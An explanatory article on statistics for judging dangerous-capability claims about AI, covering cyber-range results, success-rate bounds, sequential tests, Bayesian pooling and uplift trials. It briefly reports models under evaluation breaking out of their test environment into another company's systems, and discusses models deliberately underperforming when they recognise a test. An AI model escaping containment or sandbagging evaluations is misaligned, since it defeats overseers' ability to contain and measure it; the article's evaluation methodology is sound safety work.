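# Statistical methods for assessing contested dangerous-capability claims from limited evidence

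## What dangerous-capability claims assert, and why they are hard to test

A dangerous-capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that causes serious harm. These claims are usually about hacking, designing biological weapons or manipulating people. AI developers weigh them when deciding whether to release a model, and governments do so when deciding what to regulate. The evidence comes mostly from evaluations, in which researchers give a model tasks that stand in for the harmful act and count how often it succeeds. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort researchers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and multiple attempts.

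*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A high score alone does not make a capability dangerous, because the danger also depends on who has the model and what they already have. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment helps a state with a nuclear industry more than a private person, because it does not supply centrifuges.

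### Five claims about one kind of attack

An attacker who already has a foothold in a company's computer network may try to take over the network. People make at least five distinct claims about AI and this kind of attack, and often conflate them.

| What the claim asserts | In the network example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a task at some rate | The model takes over a test network in a given share of attempts | Repeated runs under stated conditions |
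| Access makes people more capable | Novices with the model take over more networks than novices with a search engine | Similar groups of people, with and without access |
| Capability is growing faster than before | The length of attack that models can complete doubles in less time than it used to | Many models on one scale, over a period long enough to estimate two rates |
| AI caused a given incident | A particular company would have kept control of its network if the attackers had had no AI | A reconstruction of the event, and an estimate of how it would have gone without AI |
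| A danger level will arrive by some date | By 2028 a model will take over well-defended networks unaided | A level that someone can measure, and a projection with its error |

Success rates have the best evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by having them attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According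 to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth lost to an infrastructure fault.

None of this measures uplift, which is how much more people achieve with AI access than with the tools they would otherwise use. AISI did not test how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The nearest evidence comes from a trial at the research organisation RAND, in which 157 people, half of them with AI access, attempted three chains of attack (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). AI access raised novices' completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points. Almost everyone failed the harder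 chains, with or without AI.

That trial ended in January 2026. By April, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on its own, and it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in all (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, so novices could plausibly have done the same. But because the researchers ran the agent themselves, the retest measures its success rate directly and gives only indirect evidence about uplift.

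AISI measures capability growth by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80% success has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

Claims about incidents concern single events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models took the steps themselves, so the records of their actions largely establish the cause, though CSIS also faults the test's safety precautions. The cause is harder to establish for an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, described as "AI-fuelled" in ITPro's *AI could soon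 operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Criminals and states attacked ministries long before they had AI, and calling AI the cause of this attack implies that without it the attackers would have failed or done less damage.

A claim about when AI will reach a dangerous capability needs to specify the level of capability. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. This definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", or whether a simulated network counts as a hardened target. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. This seems easier to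 check, but someone still has to decide what counts as AI-powered.

The ITPro article shows how easily the claims get mixed together. Within a few paragraphs, it reports the attack on the ministry, AISI's doubling times, a jump in reported AI-assisted attacks and a warning from the prime minister, Andy Burnham, of a "dangerous tipping point". Any one of these claims could be true while the others were false. For instance, a model could take over test networks every time and still give novices little help if its safeguards refused their requests. Half of the RAND participants with AI access did run into refusals.

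### Short records

Three difficulties recur across these claims: the records are short, nobody observes the world without the AI, and projections depend on a chosen model.

AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones are an example of a short record. The first version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, which looks like a large improvement.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that both versions are equally likely to succeed and that the gap arose by chance. If this were true, and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded, a gap of three or more in either direction would occur about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. This figure is the p-value. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call a difference statistically significant only when the p-value is below 5%, which is far lower than the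 37% here.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For the difference between these two versions, the interval runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points, so the later version could be somewhat worse or much better.

A test can produce a *false alarm* (Type I error), which means accepting a false claim of danger, or a *miss* (Type II error), which means failing to accept a true one. The 5% convention limits false alarms. Misses depend on *power*, the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the true success rates are 30% and 60%, ten runs of each version would give a significant result only about 12% of the time, and the other 88% would be misses. To reach 80% power, the usual target, AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each. A looser threshold would also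 reduce misses, but it would increase false alarms, so reducing both requires more data.

AISI had other evidence that the later version was stronger, including that it completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts when the earlier version had never finished it. But the non-significant comparison shows why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". If capability doubles, a study with 12% power to detect that change will still usually give a non-significant result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports no significant difference, in a laboratory trial where 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the workflow (p = 0.759). Aguirre and colleagues likewise describe their uplift estimates as generally insignificant, despite the 18 points for novices. Their harder chains had a worse problem than low power,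 because a task that nearly everyone in both groups fails is too hard to separate them. Anyone arguing that AI gives no worrying uplift has to say how much uplift would be worrying, then produce a confidence interval that lies wholly below that amount.

More runs are also the easiest evidence to get, since a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. New frontier models and long, carefully timed tasks are scarcer, and a growth claim needs both. AISI has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, with few human timings for them, and it fits its trend to a small number of models over a period of three to four doublings. Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month doubling-time estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is some reassurance that no single model drives the trend. But Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, and the suite contains nothing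 longer that could show where the model starts to fail.

### The comparison nobody observes

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system. It cannot be observed for a person, period or event in which the system was used. Trials estimate it from a second group of people, randomly assigned to go without the system. Researchers cannot do this with Britain's ministries, because they cannot put any of them in a world without AI.

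According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. What evidence would show that more capable models caused this increase? Climate scientists, who have no second Earth for comparison, divide this kind of question into detection and attribution.

Detection means showing that a change is larger than variability alone would plausibly produce. Variability is the fluctuation a record would show even without the cause under study. For the November count, detection requires knowing how much the monthly reports normally fluctuate, including fluctuations caused by changes in how readily people apply the label "AI-assisted".

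Attribution means showing which cause accounts for a detected change, and for how much of it. The change in November could have come from better models, a busy criminal group, or publicity that led more victims to report.

The label "AI-assisted" shows only that attackers used AI. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says that AI is not causing the problem and has exposed years of neglected basic security. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through four routes, such as phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, and attackers can use all four without AI. AI may still play a causal role by making these routes cheaper and quicker to use, but some unknown share of the "AI-assisted" attacks would have happened without it.

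### Projections that follow from the choice of curve

Small disagreements about the doubling time of an exponential trend become large disagreements in forecasts. In estimates made three months apart, AISI put the doubling time for time horizons at 8 months and at 4.7 months. Over two years, time horizons would grow 8-fold if they doubled every 8 months and about 34-fold if they doubled every 4.7 months.

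The choice of starting point matters as much. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the doubling time was 9.8 months counted from 2019 and 5.7 months counted from 2024. Over two years, the first rate gives about 5-fold growth and the second more than 18-fold. The token limit for each test also matters (tokens are the units of text that a model processes). When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a gain that would take about ten months at the faster of the two trends.

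The error bars around each of these curves assume that the curve has the right form, so they leave out uncertainty about the form itself, which is called structural uncertainty. A horizon in hours also does not measure how dangerous a model is. AISI says that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how these abilities will carry over to defended, real-world systems.

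### Why people who share the data still disagree

Suppose two people fully accept the 12 solves in 12 runs on Zero Energy. One is alarmed and concludes that AI acting alone now puts well-secured companies at risk, while the other, a sceptic, does not draw that conclusion.

Help Net Security lists several test conditions that the sceptic can point to. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, a Windows feature that guards credentials was disabled, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The alarmed party can reply that a larger budget, better tools or a human steering the model might have improved the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure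 than many live ones, and that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

The dispute is about how the test network relates to real ones. A thirteenth run would not settle it, because runs on this network provide no evidence about that relationship. Runs on a range with active defenders would provide some evidence.

Sometimes both sides are right but are talking about different claims. One cites the RAND trial, in which people with chatbots mostly failed, and the other cites the retest, in which an agent succeeded within the hour. People who agree on every fact can also weigh the errors differently. Faced with 3 of 10 against 6 of 10, a hospital's head of security may act at once because a miss would be ruinous, while a developer with a launch date may wait for more runs.

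### What a failed test is supposed to show

Most of the tests discussed so far have been successes. Safety arguments rely on failures, and reasoning from failures needs more support. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute identify two premises on which such arguments often rest.

The first premise is that if a model does not show a capability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm with it. The companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), sets out the conditions for this to hold. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant threat. Success at the test task must be necessary for success at the harmful one, because otherwise a model could fail the test and still cause the harm another way. The evaluators must also have elicited the model's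 capabilities well enough. The paper's example of weak elicitation is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in one benchmark. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. This is slightly too strong statistically, because repeated failures do limit how high the success rate could be under the tested conditions, but it is right about untested conditions. How much this matters depends on the threat. To assess the risk of human misuse, evaluators need only get more out of the model than attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart grant that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, though perhaps not a hostile state. To assess the risk from a model acting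 on its own, evaluators would have to find the true limit of its capabilities, and the model might underperform on purpose.

The second premise is that precursor capabilities appear before dangerous ones, early enough for evaluators to notice them and act. This can fail if the dangerous capability follows the precursor sooner than the next test, or if one underlying advance produces both at once. It also fails if the dangerous capability never needed the supposed precursor.

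Results from AISI's cyber ranges are mixed evidence for it. The warning did come first, since Mythos Preview completed the weakly defended network in April, before the Astra models completed the hardened one. Yet even after the April result, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In the published results for that range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, two models succeeded in every completed run, and no model had a success rate in between.

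## Repeated tests of a single model

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but how much that shows depends on the number of runs. Statisticians usually treat such a record as *binomial*, assuming that every run has the same probability of success, p, and that no run affects another. The probability of exactly k successes in n runs is then C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

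### What a clean record rules out

When a model never succeeds, k is zero and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. A model with a 50% success rate has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures nearly rule out a rate that high. With a 10% success rate the chance is 35%, so ten failures are weak evidence against that rate.

The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n clean runs would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. Ten clean runs give an upper bound of 26%, and it takes 299 to bring the bound below 1%.

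| Clean runs | Highest rate still open | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column accounts for attackers being able to try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Whether this matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone probing software for flaws can fail 99 times and lose little, but someone whose failed intrusions alert the defenders may get only a few attempts.

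To show that an attacker's chance of succeeding even once is below 5%, evaluators therefore need about 58 runs without a success for every attempt they expect the attacker to make. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and 5,841 runs nearly $1 million.

### Testing for absence

Developers and regulators often want to conclude that a model lacks a capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator picks a threshold success rate, p₀, and takes as the null hypothesis that the model succeeds at least that often. "Absent" then means that the model's success rate is below p₀, and the evaluator may conclude this only if a model with a success rate of p₀ would have at most a 5% chance of producing as few successes as the tests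 found.

This reverses the usual roles of the two errors. The 5% now limits misses, and an evaluator with too little data has to leave the claim of danger standing. (Which way round to set up the test depends on what each error costs.)

For a threshold of 1%, the exact test needs 299 runs if the evaluator allows no successes, 473 if they allow one and 628 if they allow two. Allowing some successes is often worth the extra runs. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would pass the 299-run test only 74% of the time, but would pass the 473-run test 92% of the time.

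Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Ten runs, for example, can't show that a model's success rate is below 20%, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing all ten. The evaluators could have calculated this before the first run.

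A *sequential* test can reduce the number of runs needed by letting the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio between two hypotheses after each run. Suppose the hypotheses are a dangerous success rate of 1% and an acceptable one of 0.1%. The ratio starts at 1, and higher values favour the acceptable rate. Each failed run multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

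Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of clearing a model with the dangerous rate and a 20% risk of not clearing one with the acceptable rate. They declare the capability absent if the ratio reaches 16 (0.80/0.05) and stop without clearing the model if it falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95). A model that never succeeds clears the test after 307 runs. A success in the first 83 runs ends the test without clearing the model, and a later one adds 254 clean runs to the number required. The smallest fixed test with the same error limits takes 473 runs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving at up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

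Vaccine researchers use a simpler version in *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024), where the trial stops once the number of side effects passes a preset limit. An evaluator who requires 299 runs without a success could likewise stop at the first success. This saves runs only when the model has the capability.

The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance. Suppose they start a new batch of 299 trials whenever the model succeeds, and report only a batch with no successes. If they allow up to three batches, they would clear a model with a 1% success rate about 14% of the time, nearly three times the 5% risk they claim to accept.

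Testing for many capabilities at once causes a similar problem. If a model is exactly at the danger threshold for 20 capabilities and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 capabilities and a danger threshold of 1%, each capability then needs 597 clean runs instead of 299.

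The *Simes* correction is less strict. It orders the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 2 × 5%/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. If two capabilities have p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the evaluator can clear neither under Bonferroni, because both exceed 0.025. Under Simes, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that both reach the threshold, because the larger p-value is below 0.05. Each p-value is also below 0.05 on its own, so the evaluator can then clear both capabilities, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

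Evaluators need a correction for multiple testing when they clear capabilities one by one, but not if their only claim is that the model has none of the 20 capabilities and they make it only when all 20 tests pass at the 5% level. The risk of a false claim is then at most 5%, because if the model had even one of the capabilities, the test for that capability would have to pass wrongly.

### Rates too low to test

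A threshold of 1% may be far too high for catastrophic harms, and halving the threshold doubles the number of runs required. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Aviation standards require catastrophic failures of flight-control systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of 3/n, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

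Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both from 1993, concluded that testing alone cannot establish rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if the only evidence is a period of operation without failure, the chance of another such period of the same length is only about even. Likewise, if every success rate for a model seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n clean runs the probability that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over half however large n is.

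Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test record with no harmful answers should change someone's beliefs about a model's harm rate. She compares a harm rate with half that rate. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the record is under the lower rate. Multiplying the prior odds in favor of the lower rate by this ratio gives the updated odds. For 520 harmful prompts without a harmful answer, the ratio is about 14 when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only 1.3 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Even 100,000 such prompts would less than double the odds if the higher rate were below about 1 in 70,000.

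Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks, and her figures support her for common harms. A benchmark run with no harmful answers is stronger evidence about whether a model's rate of harmful answers is as high as 1% than a single harmful answer is. One harmful answer in 520 favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five. But that one answer is enough to show that the model can produce the harm.

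### Mythos Preview's successes

Likewise, when Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones on the AISI attack range, it proved that it could take over that network, and no number of later failures would undo this. Its success rate is much less certain. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval contains every rate that a two-sided binomial test would not reject. The first version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 7% to 65%. The later version finished 6 of 10, which gives about 26% to 88%. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, but the interval still extends down to 74%.

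The two Mythos intervals mostly overlap, and Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of about 0.37, so the two counts alone don't establish an improvement. A *Bayesian* analysis of the same counts gives a result that sounds quite different. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing which success rates seemed plausible before the models were tested, and updates it with the results to get a *posterior*. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely for both versions, the posterior probability that the later version is better is about 90%.

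Both numbers are correct. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the versions are equally good, whereas the 90% is the probability that the later version is better, given the counts and the prior. I would not rely on the 90%, though, because it comes from a prior in which the two rates are unrelated.

 Two versions of one model are likely to perform similarly, and a prior that reflected this would bring the figure down.

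### Error bars in small samples

Many published evaluations use a quicker formula for their error bars, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, and it can be very inaccurate with few observations. For 1 success in 10 runs, it gives an interval from −9% to 29%. For 0 in 10, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove the capability absent.

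An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true rate. The binomial formula gives coverage directly. With ten runs and a true rate of 10%, the quick formula has only 65% coverage, almost entirely because 35% of such studies produce no successes and so give an interval of zero width. With ten runs, coverage is 40% at a true rate of 5% and about 10% at a true rate of 1%. Even with 100 runs, coverage at a true rate of 1% is only 63%.

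Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions each. The quick formula and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, both fell well short of their stated coverage in the small samples. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did well throughout, and so did the *Wilson interval*, which computes the margin of error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one.

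Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to the exact interval, which they consider too wide. With ten runs and a true rate of 10%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 93% of the time and the exact interval 99%. For a safety claim, the extra width may be welcome because it makes the interval less likely to rule out a dangerous rate.

The main simulation favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the sample size increased.

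### When runs are not independent

All of these intervals assume independent runs, but runs on the same task usually have similar results because a model tends to solve a given task nearly every time or hardly ever. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If evaluators run each task m times, N total runs carry about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs.

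*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates ρ from 99 coding problems, which each model attempted five times. The median ρ was 0.74 with a detailed prompt and 0.77 with a minimal one. At 0.74, a model's 495 runs give about as much information as 125 independent ones. Unlimited reruns of the same 99 problems would raise that number only to about 133, so evaluators who want a more precise estimate need more problems.

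The interval of 7% to 65% from the AISI counts therefore describes Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones. All ten runs used that one network, so they are a sample of one for estimating the model's success rate on company networks in general. The ten runs of 32 steps also do not amount to 320 observations, because a model that gets stuck at an early step never attempts the later ones.

The attacker's 63% also changes if the 1% is an average over very different targets rather than the chance for every attempt. With a correlation of 0.74, as in the coding problems, 100 attempts on one randomly chosen target would succeed at least once only about 2.6% of the time, because every attempt would fail on most targets. An attacker who doesn't care which target they breach can try 100 different ones once each and still have a 63% chance, so a low average rate is more worrying in that case.

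Ignoring these correlations makes error bars too small. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) finds that repeated evaluations on two benchmarks varied more than binomial sampling predicts. Allowing for this extra variation barely changed the ranking of the models but substantially increased the uncertainty around each score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) concludes from 60,000 runs on a software-engineering benchmark that reported improvements of 2 to 3 percentage points may be noise.

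One remedy, proposed in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), is a bootstrap that first resamples the scenarios and then the runs within each one, so that the interval reflects both kinds of variation. This works poorly with very few scenarios, since there is little to resample. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, standard errors adjusted for clustering also failed in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

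### Pooling tasks with HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model, built by AISI researchers for general use. The model is *hierarchical*, meaning that it jointly estimates a success rate for each task or group of tasks and how much those rates differ. It pulls each task's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly when the task has few runs. This is a compromise between averaging all the runs together, which hides the differences between tasks, and analysing each task separately, which leaves very little data for each.

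The simplest version gives each group j a success rate p_j and assumes that the log-odds, ln(p_j/(1 − p_j)), follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It starts with priors on μ and σ, then uses the data to estimate them together with the individual rates. A small σ means the groups are alike, so the statistical model pools them heavily.

Luettgau and colleagues give an example using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all questions is 78%, mainly because most of them were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two groups' scores. Which estimate is better depends on the claim, since neither weighting has any particular connection to real-world use.

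The choice of prior hardly matters with thousands of answers, but with ten runs it can matter more than the data. The table below shows this for one task at which the model never succeeds. Each prior is a beta distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about a rate.

| Prior belief about the success rate | 95% upper bound before testing | After 0 of 10 | After 0 of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 24% | 1.0% |
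| Probably around half, Beta(5, 5) | 75% | 42% | 2.9% |
| Probably around 1%, Beta(1, 99) | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.75% |

An evaluator with the last prior could report after ten runs that the success rate is below 2.7%. But the runs contributed almost nothing to that conclusion, because the evaluator already believed the rate was below 3.0%.

The prior on σ is easier to overlook. Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on one task and 2 of 10 on another, and fix the overall average at 50%. The most probable success rates are about 71% and 29% if σ is 1, but 51% and 49% if σ is 0.1. In the Claude example, the prior on σ favours values around 0.1 or less. The thousands of answers in that example easily overrode the prior, but twenty runs would not. If the first task were the dangerous one, anyone who copied that prior would badly underestimate the danger.

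Luettgau and colleagues answer the general complaint about priors by arguing that Bayesians at least have to state their assumptions, so others can criticise them. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking, before looking at the data, that these priors imply sensible results. For a safety claim, it would also help to report the result under several priors, including that of someone who expects the model to succeed.

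They also suggest that a Bayesian analysis can show two models to be equivalent when the narrower of their two intervals lies wholly inside the wider one. This rule is risky in small samples. Suppose one model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and another in 500 of 1,000. With uniform priors, their intervals run from 11% to 61% and from 47% to 53%, so they count as equivalent under this rule. Yet the first model's success rate could easily be 20%, far below any plausible rate for the second. A claim of equivalence needs a margin fixed in advance and an interval for the difference in success rates that lies within that margin.

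Hierarchical models have an advantage when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on question-answering benchmarks and an agentic one. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. However, a strong prior can keep estimates stable even when they are wrong.

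### From "failed here" to "cannot"

Even when 299 independent runs with no successes give a valid upper bound of 1% on the success rate, that bound applies only to the tasks and elicitation used. As Kaur points out, a harm rate depends on both the model and how evaluators prompt it, score its answers and choose the threat to test.

Doubts about elicitation limit what more runs can achieve. Someone might start with even odds that a model has a capability that would show up in 1% of well-elicited runs. If they trust the elicitation completely, 299 clean runs lower their probability to about 5%. If they instead think there is a 10% chance that the prompts and tools were so poor that even a capable model would fail every time, the same 299 runs lower it only to 13%. After 3,000 runs it is 9%, and further runs won't lower it any more. At that point, the evaluators would do better to spend their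 money on improving the elicitation.

A model that recognises the test and underperforms on purpose creates the same problem. Its 299 failures all follow from one decision, so they are closer to one observation than to 299.

The bound also depends on how accurately the runs are scored. If a grader catches only half of the real successes, 299 runs with no recorded success are compatible with a true rate of 2%, twice the usual bound. Evaluators often use another language model as the grader, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that researchers commonly analyze the raw scores without correcting for the grader's mistakes.

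Extending the bound to other tasks requires a further argument. If the evaluators drew their tasks at random from the kind of task they care about, ordinary sampling theory covers the rest of that kind, but for most threats nobody has a list of tasks to draw from. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when results on some members of a task family can guarantee anything about the whole family. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about how the tasks are related. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. That is fair if "rule out" means under any elicitation, but tests can still support a claim that the success rate is below 1% on stated tasks, with a stated budget and stated tools.

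### Easy tests and hard tests

The value of a failure also depends on how hard the test was. The table gives made-up but plausible pass rates for models with and without a dangerous capability. The last two columns show how each result changes the odds that a model has the capability.

| Test | Pass rate with the capability | Pass rate without it | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
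|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | × 1.6 | ÷ 8 |
| Hard | 30% | 1% | × 30 | ÷ 1.4 |

Failing the easy test is good evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would almost certainly have passed. Passing it shows little, since many harmless models pass too. Passing the hard test is good evidence of danger, but failing it shows little, because a dangerous model could also fail. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, the hard test, is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't take over a less well-defended network.

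The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the pass rates of dangerous and safe models. In an example from Kaur, a red-teaming campaign draws out the harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign of this kind provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence of safety.

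As models pass the easy tests, those tests stop being useful for showing that the models are safe, and evaluators need harder tests to show that they are dangerous. The blog post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues for moving to them sooner. One reader replied that evaluators should have tests at several levels of danger. The post gives the months it can take a novice to learn to use a pipette as an example of a barrier, but the reader, who learned as a high-school intern, doubted it. If the reader is right, a model that teaches pipetting removes an obstacle that stopped few people.

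Tests at several levels also need to cover high enough levels. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models what happens when they don't. In one scenario, the rate at which tests detect dangers drops suddenly to 10% once capability passes a certain level. Beyond that level, the evaluators' estimate falls increasingly behind the model's actual capability, and they notice that it has crossed the danger threshold late, if at all.

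## Randomised trials of people with and without AI

Tests of a model on its own leave out the person who would use it. A model can contain dangerous knowledge and still be little help to a novice who asks the wrong questions or can't carry out its advice. To measure uplift, researchers give some people access to AI, withhold it from others and compare how often each group succeeds.

Researchers can report a trial's result as a difference or a ratio. If 10% of people succeed with ordinary tools and 15% succeed when they also have AI, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio as the main measure, partly because it allows comparisons between studies that score performance on different scales. However, a ratio alone doesn't show the absolute change. A fivefold uplift could take the success rate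 from 0.1% to 0.5%, which means 4 extra successes among 1,000 people who try, or from 15% to 75%, which means 600.

Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody does, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the AI has given people an entirely new capability. That is reasonable in a large trial. But if ten people each have a 6.6% chance of succeeding without AI, there is a 51% chance that all ten fail, and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

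### What randomisation supplies

The effect of AI on one person is the difference between their results with and without it, but researchers cannot observe both. They can estimate the average effect of access across a group by randomly assigning who gets AI, so that talent, patience and experience have no influence on the assignment. The success rate of the people without AI (the control group) estimates what the AI group would have achieved without it. Subtracting that rate from the AI group's success rate gives an estimate of this effect.

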